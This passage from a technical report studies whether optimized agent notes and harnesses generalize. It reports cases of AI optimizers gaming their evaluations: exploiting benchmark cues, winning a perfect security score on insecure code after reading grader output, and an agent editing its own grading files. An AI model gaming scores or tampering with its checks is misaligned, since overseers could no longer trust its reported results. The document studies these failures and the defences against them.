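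If the short text made errors on 20% of the 100 tasks, its true error rate is at most 71%, which is a weak but informative limit. For the long text, the same measured error gives a limit of 244%, which is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 100%. With 100 tasks, the guarantee is uninformative for any text longer than about 200 tokens. Reducing the margin between the measured error and the limit to 10 points for the 1,000-token text would take about 50,000 tasks.

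The notes may still work on new tasks even when the bound guarantees nothing. The bound has to cover the worst text of the same length as the notes, and a thousand tokens can hold short answers to many of the 100 tasks. Such a text would have a low measured error but would not help on other tasks. The formula depends only on length and probability, so it doesn't distinguish that text from a thousand tokens of sound advice.

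Held-out tasks give a much smaller margin. If the 100 tasks played no part in writing one finished set of notes, the margin is 0.12 regardless of the notes' description length. If the developer uses the tasks to choose among 20 finished versions, $\ln 20$ replaces the description length in the formula and the margin is 0.17. GEPA's validation set comes close to this case, but validation scores also decide which prompts GEPA rewrites next, so later candidates depend on them. ACE, Dynamic Cheatsheet and Training-Free GRPO have no validation step to provide this protection.

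Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, tried to reduce the penalty for the text itself by choosing a better $P$. Akinwande and colleagues had earlier used a language model's probabilities as $P$ and obtained limits within a few points of the true error, but only with plentiful data. With fewer than about 1,000 examples, Madras and colleagues found that this approach gave limits too loose to guarantee anything. They instead gave the language model a sentence about the task before computing a prompt's probability. This makes prompts that suit the task more probable, which reduces their penalty.

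They tested this by having Gemini 2.0 Flash, the frozen model, decide whether online comments are hate speech. The search minimized a variant of the bound above instead of the error rate. Without the introductory sentence, it chose "Is this message hateful or discriminatory?", with a guaranteed error of at most 88.2% at 90% confidence. With the sentence, which gave a better $P$, it chose "Is this hate speech?", and the guarantee improved to 46.8%, slightly better than a coin toss. That prompt's actual error on test comments was 11.2%.

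The same experiment contains a clear case of overfitting. A search for accuracy alone produced a long question that listed race, religion, ethnicity and other characteristics. Its error rate was 8.7% on the tuning examples and 14.1% on the test comments, while a plain handwritten question had error rates of 17.5% in tuning and 14.5% in the test. Tuning therefore halved the error on the tuning examples but barely changed it on the test comments. This is only one dataset and one model, but the result matches what the theory predicts.

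The theory is less helpful for playbooks. The bound is looser for text to which a language model assigns low probability, and useful notes are often text of this kind. For example, a language model would not predict that a particular music app returns its playlists in pages of a certain size, which is why the note is useful. Only tests on new tasks can show whether notes like that still work there.

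### GEPA's prompts on new tasks

Agrawal and colleagues define the generalization gap as the difference between a prompt's final test score and its best validation score. They show the gaps in a chart but not in a table. They interpret them as showing that GEPA's instructions carry over to new tasks better than the worked examples that other optimizers insert into prompts. A 2024 study found the opposite, and they attribute the difference partly to newer models following instructions better.

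GEPA tuned prompts for two frozen models, Qwen3 8B (a small open model) and GPT-4.1 Mini, on six benchmarks each. The tuned prompt beat the seed prompt on the test set in all 12 cases. GPT-4.1 Mini's score on HotpotQA rose from 38.00 to 69.00. The smallest gain was 1.71 points on 294 tasks, which could easily be due to chance.

GEPA's prompts carried some details from the search tasks. The HotpotQA prompt for GPT-4.1 Mini includes a sample query about the population of the Madeira archipelago in 2011. The advice around it is general (look for whatever the first search missed), and the example evidently did little harm.

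Other tuned prompts ended below their seeds. Agrawal and colleagues report 54 test results for prompt optimizers, counting GEPA with and without its merging extension separately, and nine of them are lower than the untuned prompt's score. These are five of the nine:

| Frozen model | Optimizer | Benchmark | Seed | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | GEPA+Merge | IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.90 | 28.23 |
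| Qwen3 8B | MIPROv2 | AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 27.33 | 20.00 |
| Qwen3 8B | MIPROv2 | LiveBench-Math | 48.70 | 46.60 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Trace | PUPA (answering without leaking private details) | 78.57 | 74.18 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Trace | AIME 2025 | 49.33 | 45.33 |

The GEPA+Merge result is the more instructive of the two large falls. GEPA's final choice includes the seed as a candidate, so the merged prompts must have scored at least as well as the seed on the 300 validation tasks. On the 294 test tasks, they scored 8.67 points lower than the seed. The search and validation tasks came from a separate training collection that doesn't contain the 58 constraints IFBench tests. This difference probably explains the fall, because validation on the old constraints can't show how a prompt will handle new ones.

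Merging raised GPT-4.1 Mini's score on the same benchmark from 47.79 to 55.95, so it doesn't always hurt. Agrawal and colleagues attribute Qwen3 8B's drop to the merging schedule, which was the same for both models and suited Qwen3 8B badly. The drop is a little over two standard errors if the model's two scores are independent, so chance probably doesn't explain all of it.

MIPROv2, an optimizer that tunes instructions and worked examples together, here proposed 18 sets of each and had 45 AIME problems for validation. At the seed's accuracy, the standard error on 45 problems is 6.6 points, so the top scorer among 18 equally good, independent prompts would score about 12 points above its true accuracy on average. A validation set of that size is unreliable for choosing which prompt to keep.

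The test was small too. The model had five attempts at each of 30 problems, so the fall from 27.33 to 20.00 is 11 fewer correct answers out of 150. That isn't enough to establish that the tuned prompt was worse than the seed, but there is no sign that it was better.

Notes could also fit the quirks of the model they were tuned with, but the evidence is fairly reassuring. Prompts that GEPA tuned for Qwen3 8B improved GPT-4.1 Mini by 9.00 points on average, compared with 12.19 for prompts tuned directly on GPT-4.1 Mini.

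Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?*, found something similar for models that answer questions about images. They tuned text prompts on three such models and moved them unchanged to a fourth, where they beat a prompt that TextGrad, a rival optimizer, had tuned on that model by 1.2 to 2.8 points. This comparison somewhat overstates the moved prompts' advantage, because the strongest rival optimizer scored 72.0 on the fourth model, while the weakest moved prompt scored about 71.5.

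### Does Training-Free GRPO avoid overfitting?

The Youtu-Agent team claims in the abstract of *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* that learning through notes "avoids the common issue of overfitting". Their main evidence is from AIME. Besides the rise from 80.0% to 82.7% on the 2024 problems, notes learned from 100 problems in another maths collection raised DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus's score from 67.9% to 73.3% on the 2025 problems.

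Those gains of 2.7 and 5.4 points come from two sets of 30 problems each. The team ran every problem 32 times, so the scores are fairly precise for those 60 problems, but extra runs can't make up for testing so few. A gain of 5.4 points on 30 problems is about one and a half problems, and notes that happened to suit two of the thirty could account for it.

Other results make luck less plausible. The team reports AIME results for five combinations of model and tools, and all ten differences are positive, ranging from 1.1 to 5.9 points. These differences reuse the same 60 problems, so they are weaker evidence than ten separate tests would be. The team also asked the model to write the same number of lessons without learning from any attempts. Those lessons left the scores slightly below the baseline (79.8% and 67.3%), so the gain seems to come from the attempts and scores.

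These results don't rule out overfitting, because notes can help on new tasks and still help far more on the tasks they were tuned on. To measure the difference, the team would have to compare the gain on the 100 training problems with the gain on fresh problems from the same collection, but they tested on AIME instead. Their results support the narrower claim that some of the notes' content carries over to a different set of competition problems.

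On the full WebWalkerQA web-search benchmark, notes from 100 training queries raised DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus's score from 63.2% to 67.8%. On a sample of 51 questions, the same method lowered the score of QwQ-32B, a smaller reasoning model, from 27.5% to 25.5%. The team suggests that the method may need a capable model to work, but the QwQ-32B run is too small to show either harm or benefit. The model's score fell by one question, from 14 correct answers to 13, and the share of questions it solved at least once in three tries rose by one question, from 43.1% to 45.1%.

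The team's argument that notes generalize better than trained weights also rests on an uneven comparison. They showed that a model trained on maths did badly on web search (18.3%, against 31.9% before training). For their own method, they loaded maths notes for the maths problems and web notes for the web questions. Being able to swap notes is an advantage, but they didn't test whether maths notes hurt an agent searching the web, which would be the matching experiment.

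### Which questions the notes win and lose

The most direct measurement comes from Mitra and Mahmud's *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026). They used GPT-5 to rewrite prompts for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini in up to three rounds, on tasks covering law, general knowledge, instruction following, maths and privacy. Of their 19 searches, 17 returned an edited prompt and two kept the original prompt.

| Searches that returned an edited prompt | Number | Mean gain on validation | Mean gain on test |
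|---|---|---|---|
| General-knowledge subjects (MMLU) | 10 | +2.9 | +2.6 |
| The other four benchmarks | 7 | +15.0 | +8.9 |
| All | 17 | +7.9 | +5.2 |

About two thirds of the average gain on validation carried over to the test. Of the 12 prompts that improved on validation, nine also improved on the test and three got worse.

The gains shrank most on a legal task, deciding whether a statement counts as hearsay under US law. The two tuned prompts gained 12 and 20 points on validation. On the test, one lost 2.0 points and the other gained 2.0, a change of one question out of 49 in each case. The validation set had 25 questions. On a set that size, the best of three equally good, independent prompts would look about 8 points better than it is, so luck could explain a good part of the validation gains.

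Selection wasn't the only cause of the shrinkage in this study. From the second round on, GPT-5 read the validation questions whose results had changed, along with their correct answers, so it could write lessons from the same questions that decided which prompt to keep. The averages don't separate selection bias from overfitting to the questions GPT-5 read. GEPA doesn't show its optimizer model the validation tasks, so its shrinkage may well be smaller.

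Mitra and Mahmud also counted the test questions that changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong. On the hearsay task, the net change was one question, but 13 answers changed for one model and 17 for the other. In five of the nine configurations they report, the number of changed answers was at least five times the net change. A developer who looks only at the average could replace the refund agent's notes, see no difference, and miss that a quarter of the customers now get different treatment.

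On the hearsay task, showing the optimizer model which questions its last edit had fixed and broken reduced the number of changed answers on the search set by about 40%, but it didn't raise test accuracy.

A separate diagnostic run shows how closely notes can fit the tasks they are tuned on. Accuracy on the test examples was 95.3% when the optimizer model could read feedback on them and 73.4% when it couldn't. The higher figure overstates by about 22 points how well the notes work on tasks they were not tuned on.

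Mitra and Mahmud ran each search with a single random seed, and the test sets held between 30 and 66 questions, so individual results could easily go the other way in a repeat. The average over 17 prompts is more reliable, though it weights gains by percentage points alone, whether a subject gained ten questions or one.

### Harder and shifted tasks

The merged GEPA prompt may have failed on IFBench because the test questions differed in kind from the tuning ones. Fu and colleagues call this failure *prompt distributional overfitting*, and they blame the long prompts and narrow rules that tuning tends to produce. Their measure multiplies length by narrowness:

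$$I(p) = |p|_{\text{tok}} \cdot (1 - \bar{s}(p)).$$

Here $|p|_{\text{tok}}$ is the number of tokens in prompt $p$, and $\bar{s}(p)$ is the average share of inputs to which its rules apply. A 100-token prompt whose rules apply to 80% of inputs on average has an inefficiency of $100 \times 0.2 = 20$. If tuning turns it into a 600-token prompt whose rules apply to 30% of inputs, its inefficiency rises to $600 \times 0.7 = 420$. Ideally, the search would minimize the error plus a penalty proportional to $I(p)$.

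Counting tokens is easy, but nobody can directly measure how widely a rule applies. TextReg, their optimizer, therefore relies on a language model's judgement:

1. Before each rewrite, a language model sorts the feedback into general rules, patches for a single case and matters of style. It keeps only the general rules. A running list records how often each rule has come up, and a rule that recurs counts as more likely to be general.
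2. After each rewrite, a program checks whether the prompt has grown by more than a set proportion, and a language model judges whether its rules have become narrower. If either has happened, another call writes an instruction to shorten or generalize the prompt.
3. The next rewrite receives both the task feedback and that instruction. If the two conflict, the correction for the task takes priority.

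On reasoning tasks that differed from the ones used for tuning, TextReg beat TextGrad by up to 11.8% and REVOLVE, an optimizer that tracks how answers change from round to round, by up to 16.5%. These are the largest gains across several benchmarks, so a typical gain will be smaller.

Filtering out narrow rules can also remove rules the agent needs. Suppose the refund shop has one odd rule, that customers can return gift cards only within seven days. The rule applies to few questions and may appear only once in the search set, so it looks like a patch for a single case, and TextReg would probably discard it. Filtering works best for reasoning tasks, where a good general method covers most cases, and less well for jobs made up of many small facts.

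Other, weaker evidence supports keeping notes short. Agrawal and colleagues found that higher-scoring optimizers tended to write shorter prompts, and GEPA's were up to 9.2 times shorter than MIPROv2's. But much of the text in MIPROv2's prompts is worked examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

### When fitting the tasks is the aim

Dynamic Cheatsheet's best-known result, reported by Suzgun and colleagues, is on the Game of 24. GPT-4o solved about 10% of 100 puzzles with a plain prompt, 19% with fuller instructions and an empty memory, and 99% with the retrieval variant's memory. So most of the gain came from storing and reusing a Python program that searches for a solution. On a task of filling in missing arithmetic operators, the same kind of reuse raised the accuracy of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 45–50% to 98–100%.

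The memory doesn't overfit the tasks in this report's sense, because the agent answers each puzzle before it can learn from it, and the program works on any four numbers. But the puzzles all have the same form, so one program is enough for all of them, and the score is weak evidence of how the memory would do on other tasks. On graduate-level science questions, which no single program could answer, the method raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy by about 9%.

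The gain also depended on the model discovering that it could search for solutions with a program, and not every model did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept working through the Game of 24 by hand, and its score went from 12% to 14%. Suzgun and colleagues chose the game to test systematic search and strategic reasoning, but GPT-4o's 99% shows that it can write a search program and keep using it. The score is a fair measure of how reliably GPT-4o can solve the puzzles this way, but it doesn't show how well the model reasons about numbers.

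Agrawal and colleagues also used GEPA's "overfit" mode, which searches and validates on the same tasks, to have GPT-4o write short programs, called kernels, for a specialized AMD processor. They measured how much of the processor's capacity for parallel arithmetic each kernel used. GPT-4o alone averaged 4.25%, even with up to ten rounds of corrections. It reached 16.33% with passages retrieved from technical manuals, and 19.03% with both the passages and MIPROv2. GEPA's search reached 30.52% without the retrieved passages.

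The 30.52% comes from kernels that GEPA found during its search. A held-out test isn't needed here, because the product is the finished code and the developer can run every kernel before using it. The measurement still has to reflect what the developer wants from the code, which a held-out test can't check in any setting. When Agrawal and colleagues used a single prompt from the search for all the kernels, the average was 26.85%. Most of the gain therefore came from advice that worked across the whole set, even though GEPA was free to fit each kernel separately.

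## Can notes exploit the scorer and still pass a held-out test?

Notes can exploit the scorer and still pass a held-out test because the test normally changes only the questions. The new questions come from the same benchmark, so the scorer, tools, file names and document layouts stay the same. A trick that depends on any of these also works on the new questions. Note B, the refund agent's rule about adding a citation line, is an example.

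Most of the evidence comes from 2026 studies that optimized a whole harness, both code and text. The few experiments in them that changed only text are the most informative about notes.

### What new questions leave unchanged

Suppose the refund agent's search tool returns five policy pages for each question, and the page with the answer happens to come first for 90% of questions. The untuned agent reads all five pages and answers 60% of questions correctly. The optimizer model then writes Note D, "open only the first result and answer from it". The agent now answers 80% of questions correctly when the answer is on the first page, and none otherwise. Its accuracy rises to 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% on the search set and on new questions, however many are tested.

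Then the shop replaces its search tool, and the new one returns pages in random order. The correct page comes first one time in five, so the agent with Note D gets 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% right. The untuned agent still gets 60%. Note D raised accuracy by 12 points before the change and now lowers it by 44.

*Bad Genius* calls a trick like Note D a *benchmark-wide shortcut*. It relies on something that solving the task doesn't require but that goes with the right answer throughout the benchmark, such as a file name or the order of search results. To detect one, the researchers keep the tasks and change how the benchmark presents them. If $G_{\text{rel}}$ is a tuned harness's gain over the initial harness on the benchmark as released, and $G_b$ is its gain on altered version $b$, the loss is

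$$\Delta_b = G_{\text{rel}} - G_b.$$

For Note D, the formula gives 0.12 − (−0.44) = 0.56. It compares gains because an alteration may make the tasks harder for every agent, and a drop in score that is the same for both harnesses cancels out.

Adapting to a benchmark can be legitimate. In *Bad Genius*, writing "Answer: X" so that the scorer can parse the answer is legitimate, while preferring option C because it is often correct is a shortcut. By that standard, most of the answer-format rules that Zeng and colleagues found are legitimate.

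The notes from the refund example need different tests:

| Note | New questions, same benchmark | Same questions, new presentation | Same answers, better scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| C: stores the answers to forty search questions | Exposes it | Misses it | Misses it |
| D: opens only the first search result | Misses it | Exposes it | Misses it |
| B: always adds a citation line | Misses it | Misses it | Exposes it |

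### OfficeQA with the search results rearranged

OfficeQA Full has 246 questions about US government finances, which an agent answers by searching 697 Treasury Bulletin documents. The documents have a regular layout, and a table directly follows 95.2% of the lines that state a unit, such as "in millions of dollars". Of the questions, 58.1% mention a scale such as millions. An optimizer model could learn to look for the unit just above the table, which would work on every question in the release.

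The method in *Bad Genius*, called CHASE, uses two language models with opposite jobs. The Proposer is an optimizer model that edits the harness: the system prompt, memory, guidance, and rules for searching and using tools. The Challenger can't touch the harness and looks for a new presentation that destroys its gain. GPT-5.6 Sol filled both roles and was also the frozen model. There were three rounds, and the second stopped after step 1. A full round went like this:

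1. The Proposer wrote candidate harnesses after reading results on 49 search questions, and the program kept the best one that met the constraint in step 5.
2. The Challenger proposed eight alterations as executable specifications. A program rejected any that changed the questions, the correct answers, the information available, the tool limits or the scorer's verdicts.
3. The program tried two of the remaining alterations on another 49 questions and kept the one that destroyed more of the gain.
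4. It tested that alteration on 24 fresh questions. If the gain shrank by at least 7.5 points, the alteration joined an archive.
5. From then on, no harness could lose more than 5 points of its gain under any alteration in the archive.

Another 76 questions stayed sealed until the end.

In the first round, the Proposer added reminders to check calculations, advice about units and precision, and a code change that broadened the search. The new harness answered 8 more of the 98 search questions correctly than the initial one, a gain of 8.16 percentage points. The Challenger proposed gathering units and footnotes above each table to test whether the harness relied on their usual place.

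The program actually ran a smaller change, which moved each retrieved passage, word for word, from a field named "text" to a nested field labelled as table context. With that change, the tuned harness went from outscoring the initial one to scoring 5.10 points below it. The change also reduced the tuned harness's gain on the 24 fresh questions by about 14 points, so the effect wasn't limited to the search questions.

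It is harder to say which shortcut, if any, this exposed. *Bad Genius* only conjectures that the tuned harness relied on the usual position of units, and a follow-up test counts against this. When the researchers also moved the units and footnotes above the tables, the harness's score didn't change any further (a difference of 0.00 points, interval −3.88 to 3.67). The harness was sensitive to how the search tool labelled its output. This is a weakness, because someone may update the tool, but it's closer to brittleness than to cheating.

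### A benchmark with known shortcuts

The clearest result in *Bad Genius* comes from Syn-Ledger, a synthetic benchmark the researchers built with known shortcuts. Each of its 320 tasks requires a calculation using figures from two of twelve ledger documents. In the released version, those two documents tend to have short file names, sit in shallow folders, appear early in search results, show the needed records on the first page and use one particular table format. Each cue holds for seven in eight of the needed documents. In the neutral version, none of the cues helps identify the needed documents.

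All scores below are on 208 tasks that no method used during tuning. Meta-Harness is an earlier method in which a coding agent rewrites the harness after reading past versions, scores and records. HarnessEvolve screens its edits for leaked task details and uses separate validation tasks to choose its final harness.

| Harness | Score, released version | Score, neutral version | Gain, released | Gain, neutral |
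|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 81.89 | 15.22 | – | – |
| Meta-Harness | 82.05 | 19.87 | +0.16 | +4.65 |
| HarnessEvolve | 93.59 | 18.27 | +11.70 | +3.04 |
| CHASE | 87.18 | 38.30 | +5.29 | +23.08 |

HarnessEvolve passed the usual test, gaining almost 12 points on unseen tasks. About three quarters of that gain depended on the cues, and the rest could be noise (its interval runs from −1.44 to 7.69). A developer with only the released version would have chosen HarnessEvolve's harness, which is less than half as accurate as CHASE's when the cues are removed.

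The initial harness also lost 67 points, so the frozen model relied heavily on the cues before any tuning. The agent can open files only six times per task, and it apparently depended on the cues to choose the right files. Real benchmarks may have weaker cues than one designed to contain them.

On SWE-Bench Pro, where agents fix bugs in real software projects, the researchers changed the formatting of the bug reports and the order of fields in the tools' output. HarnessEvolve's gain fell from 8.57 to 3.81 points, and CHASE's from 11.43 to 10.48. The test had only 21 tasks with five attempts each, so HarnessEvolve's drop is 5 attempts out of 105.

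### How well the remedy works

CHASE helped only slightly on the 76 sealed OfficeQA questions. On the released version, its harness scored 68.86%, compared with 67.98% for the initial harness. With the relabelled search results, the scores were 67.98% and 64.47%, respectively. Neither difference is clearly distinguishable from zero.

The 5-point limit may have lowered performance. In the second round, one candidate beat the initial harness by 15.31 points on the released version and by 9.18 points on the altered one. CHASE rejected it because the gain had shrunk by 6.12 points. No other tuned harness met the limit, so CHASE went back to the initial harness and skipped the Challenger's steps in that round. The harness it chose in the third round had gains of 4.08 and 0.00 points on the same questions. Because the rule depends only on how much gain a harness loses between versions, it can reject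 a harness that does better on both. A rule that compared harnesses by their gain on their worse version would have kept the rejected candidate.

The Challenger can also overestimate the damage an alteration does, since it searches for the one that looks most damaging. In the third round, an alteration reduced the gain by 10.20 points on the questions where the program tried it out, but by only 4.17 on fresh ones, and it wasn't added to the archive. The same selection bias inflates the score of winning notes, and step 4 uses fresh questions to catch it.

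*Bad Genius* also proves a guarantee about how much gain survives when all shortcuts are gone. In the best case, where the archive already contains the fully neutral benchmark, the surviving gain is at least the smallest gain measured on $n$ sealed tasks across $m$ versions, minus

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4m/\alpha)}{n}},$$

with probability at least $1 - \alpha/2$. For the 76 sealed questions, two versions and $\alpha = 0.05$, this margin is about 37 points. The smallest gain was 0.88, so the guarantee says only that the tuned harness isn't more than about 36 points worse than the initial one. Nobody can check whether a real benchmark's archive contains the neutral version, either.

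The remedy has a more basic limit for this report's question. CHASE requires every alteration to leave the scorer's verdicts unchanged, so it can find Note D but never Note B. A judge that rewards citation lines will still reward them after someone reorders the search results. Finding Note B requires changing the scorer itself, as Zeng and colleagues did when they repaired the evaluations and most of the gains vanished.

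OfficeQA provides little evidence about notes alone. The first-round harness was mostly new instructions, but it also included the search change, and nobody tested the two separately. Two third-round candidates changed only instructions, and both scored slightly below the initial harness on the released version, so they had no gain that could disappear. Still, a shortcut doesn't need code, because an optimizer model could write most of the Syn-Ledger cues as a single line of text, such as "open short file names near the top of the results first".

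### A perfect score on insecure code

Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *Harmony Harness*, report a more extreme failure. They tuned harnesses on SecRepoBench, where an agent fills in missing C or C++ code in a real project. A program accepts an answer only if the project's tests pass and an attack that works on the vulnerable version of the code fails. Gemini 3.6 Flash was both the frozen model and the optimizer, which could rewrite prompts, tools and control code.

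In one variant, the optimizer model could read the grader's raw error output, and the search accepted any new harness whose pass rate on the ordinary tests hadn't dropped. The reported score on the 30 search tasks was 100%, meaning every test passed and every attack failed, compared with 46.7% for the untuned harness.

Yu and colleagues call the perfect security score an artifact because they read the code the winning harness had produced and found it wasn't secure. They don't describe how insecure code got past the attacks. The acceptance rule didn't take security into account, so the score probably came more from what the optimizer model read in the grader's output than from selection.

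Yu and colleagues give no held-out score for that harness. They say that none of its security would transfer, and they conclude that any acceptance rule needs checking on held-out tasks. That check may not be enough, because if the harness had learned to defeat the attack check in general, it could score well on every task that uses the same kind of check. In this case, reading the code revealed the problem.

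Held-out results are available for other harnesses. SecRepoBench groups tasks into families by kind of crash, and the 60 held-out tasks were split evenly between familiar and unfamiliar families. The optimizer model had rewritten one harness as a single block to raise its search score. That harness scored 35.0% on the held-out tasks, compared with 43.3% for the untuned harness.

Another method, the Darwin Gödel Machine, raised the share of attacks blocked by 20.0 points on the search tasks but did not raise it on either group of held-out tasks. Some of its harnesses treated every bug as one particular memory error, because that error was common in the search set. Testing on held-out tasks easily revealed this mistake, and would also reveal the problem with Note C.

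Yu and colleagues also tested an agent that could change the files that grade it. The agent changed them and got a perfect score, which was meaningless. In their other runs, each evaluation ran in an isolated container without network access or the held-out tasks and solutions, and a program restored the scoring files after every edit to the harness. These protections were on when the 100% score appeared. Notes can't edit files, but they can steer an agent that can, so the same protections apply.

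### How much of a gain comes from shortcuts

Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, split the gains of tuned harnesses into parts. They start with an initial harness $H_0$ and a tuned harness $\hat{H}$, and build two more:

- $H_0^{\text{scale}}$ is the initial harness with as much computation as the tuned one uses. If the tuned harness calls the model ten times per task, the initial one may run ten times and take a majority vote.
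- $\hat{H}^{\text{neutral}}$ is the tuned harness with its shortcuts switched off. A language-model agent looks for them, and a person reviews its proposals.

The gain in score $S$ then splits into three parts:

$$O = S(\hat{H}) - S(\hat{H}^{\text{neutral}}), \quad T = S(H_0^{\text{scale}}) - S(H_0), \quad G = S(\hat{H}^{\text{neutral}}) - S(H_0^{\text{scale}}).$$

$O$ is the part due to shortcuts, $T$ the part that extra computation explains, and $G$ the remainder. Ding and colleagues call $O$ overfitting, but it includes benchmark-wide shortcuts as well as overfitting to the tasks. The audit may miss some shortcuts, so they treat $O$ as a lower estimate and $G$ as an upper limit on real improvement.

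Of 25 combinations of tuning method, frozen model and benchmark, 21 had a statistically significant gain on the search set. On average, shortcuts explained 54% of the gain and extra computation 14%. Shortcuts explained about 85% of the gain on a maths benchmark (LiveMath) and ALFWorld's simulated household tasks, but about 3% on creative writing (CREATE) and software bugs (SWE-bench Verified). Tuning methods seem to exploit strong regularities when a benchmark has them. On LiveMath, for example, different methods kept finding that the same answer choice was repeatedly correct.

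In the strangest case, Meta-Harness expanded a harness for a very small model on ALFWorld from 66 to 503 lines. The finished program reached 100% success on the search tasks but never called the model. It contained fixed recipes, such as cooling things in the fridge, and a table of where 47 kinds of object usually are. Some of this is sound household knowledge, so what counts as a shortcut is partly a judgement. But the program clearly doesn't improve how the agent uses its model, and it would fail on a task phrased in a new way.

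Ding and colleagues also compared the tuned harnesses with the initial harness on held-out tasks. Shortcuts explained more than half of the gain in 12 of the 21 combinations, and nine of those 12 did no worse than the initial harness on the held-out tasks. Doing no worse is a low bar, but a developer who used only that test would have accepted all nine.

The opposite also happened with two harnesses for fixing software bugs. They had gained 8.3 and 12.5 points on the search set, and the audit found no shortcuts in either, yet both did worse than the initial harness on held-out tasks. Developers need both an audit and a held-out test, because a held-out test can reveal gains from luck that an audit can't detect.

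One of the three tuning methods, SkillOpt, changes only a skill document that the frozen model reads, which makes it the closest to notes. Three of its six runs had a significant gain, and in each of those the same model also went through Meta-Harness, which rewrites code:

| Benchmark and frozen model | Meta-Harness: gain | Meta-Harness: share from shortcuts | SkillOpt (text only): gain | SkillOpt: share from shortcuts |
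|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-4B | +60.0 | 93% | +46.2 | 44% |
| LiveMath, Qwen3.5-4B | +51.4 | 78% | +45.7 | 88% |
| SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3-4B | +27.1 | 23% | +10.4 | 0% |

Text alone gained less in all three, but on ALFWorld much more of its gain survived the audit, probably because a document can't replace the model with a hand-written controller. The model still has to read the document and act. This protection didn't help on LiveMath, where a document can state a pattern in the correct options as easily as code can. There, the tuned document was no worse than the initial one on held-out tasks. This is the most direct evidence that notes can exploit a shortcut and still pass a held-out test, but it comes from a single run.

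Text alone also produced no significant gain on creative writing, where much of the gain from code came from extra computation. Notes can prompt a model to think longer, but they can't make the harness sample many answers and combine them.

### Is a second benchmark a better test?

Shortcuts that work on one benchmark usually fail on another, because the documents, tools and regularities are different. Yu and colleagues tested this by moving harnesses between SecRepoBench and BaxBench, and compared their method with Meta-Harness. In BaxBench, agents write complete web backends and face the same kind of double check. The table gives gains over the untuned harness, in percentage points, for answers that pass both checks.

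| Method | Tuned on | Held-out tasks like the search set | Held-out tasks of new kinds | The other benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness | SecRepoBench | +6.7 | +6.6 | −3.6 |
| Meta-Harness | BaxBench | +10.7 | 0.0 | −10.0 |
| Harmony Harness | SecRepoBench | +36.7 | +30.0 | +14.2 |
| Harmony Harness | BaxBench | +19.5 | +10.7 | +23.3 |

Meta-Harness's gains held up on held-out tasks from the benchmark it was tuned on, at least on similar tasks, but became losses on the other benchmark. The held-out figures are for the version tuned for both working and secure code, and Yu and colleagues don't say which version they tested on the other benchmark. Each benchmark has only about 30 tasks per group, so a change of −3.6 points is a single task.

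Harmony Harness, the study's own method, edits both text and code and labels each change as either general or specific to the current benchmark. A change counts as general if the agent can find out the facts it needs while working. Only the general changes carry over when the harness moves to another benchmark. A playbook could use the same division, keeping lessons about refunds in general apart from facts about one shop's search tool, but the study did not test this on notes alone.

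The harness tuned on BaxBench produced working and secure code on 87.4% of the 357 short programming tasks in CWEval, against 73.1% for the same model answering in one attempt. This comparison mixes the effect of tuning with that of giving the agent a longer process, so it is weaker evidence than the results between SecRepoBench and BaxBench.

A gain on one benchmark can be real even if it disappears on a second. For example, notes about C memory errors can be excellent advice for C code but useless for a web backend. The loss doesn't matter to a developer whose agent only repairs C code.

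Good results on a held-out benchmark are weak evidence that notes don't exploit the scorer when the benchmarks have similar scorers. SecRepoBench, BaxBench and CWEval all use automatic tests of function and security, so a habit that helps code pass such tests without making it secure could work on all three. There's no sign that Harmony Harness learned such a habit, but the transfer results can't rule it out.

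*Bad Genius* ran a similar check on the second OfficeQA benchmark, Pro V2, which has 90 questions about a separate set of government documents. HarnessEvolve had the best score on the 76 sealed questions of the original benchmark (69.30%, against 67.98% for the initial harness) but the worst on Pro V2 (24.07%, against 27.04%). CHASE scored 30.37% on Pro V2. Its lead over HarnessEvolve is probably real (6.30 points, with an interval from 0.37 to 12.59), but its lead over the initial harness may not be.

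HarnessEvolve had also kept its small gain when the researchers relabelled the search results. That test did not reveal the drop on new documents, because each altered version detects only reliance on the feature it changes.

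## What happens when the scorer is a language model or there are no correct answers?

Notes tuned without correct answers usually help the agent less than notes tuned with them, and in some experiments the agent does worse than with no notes. The loss is small where the agent can still see failures, for instance when code crashes. When a language model does the scoring, the notes can also adapt to that model's preferences, which raises the score without improving the work.

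Both situations are common outside benchmarks. Nobody has an answer key for the refund agent's future customers, so the developer must either let the optimizer model decide which attempts succeeded or have a judge grade them.

### The same methods with and without answers

Zhang and colleagues tuned ACE's playbooks once with the correct answers given to the Reflector and once without. They also ran Dynamic Cheatsheet without answers, as its designers intended. In the table, FiNER involves labeling each figure in a company filing with one of 139 types, Formula involves financial calculations, and the AppWorld scores average several measures of task completion.

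| Task | Frozen model | No notes | ACE offline, with answers | ACE offline, without | Dynamic Cheatsheet, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiNER | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 70.7 | 78.3 | 71.1 | 68.3 |
| FiNER | GPT-OSS-120B | 66.6 | 73.8 | 69.7 | 55.8 |
| FiNER | GPT-5.1 | 73.5 | 81.0 | 78.2 | 70.0 |
| FiNER | Llama 3.3 70B | 62.5 | 64.9 | 64.2 | 59.0 |
| Formula | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 67.5 | 85.5 | 83.0 | 62.5 |
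| Formula | GPT-OSS-120B | 71.5 | 88.5 | 84.0 | 66.0 |
| Formula | GPT-5.1 | 73.0 | 84.5 | 76.5 | 69.0 |
| AppWorld | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 42.4 | 59.4 | 57.2 | 51.9 |
| AppWorld | GPT-OSS-120B | 34.6 | 40.5 | 39.4 | 33.1 |
| AppWorld | GPT-5.1 | 54.2 | 60.2 | 61.3 | 58.9 |

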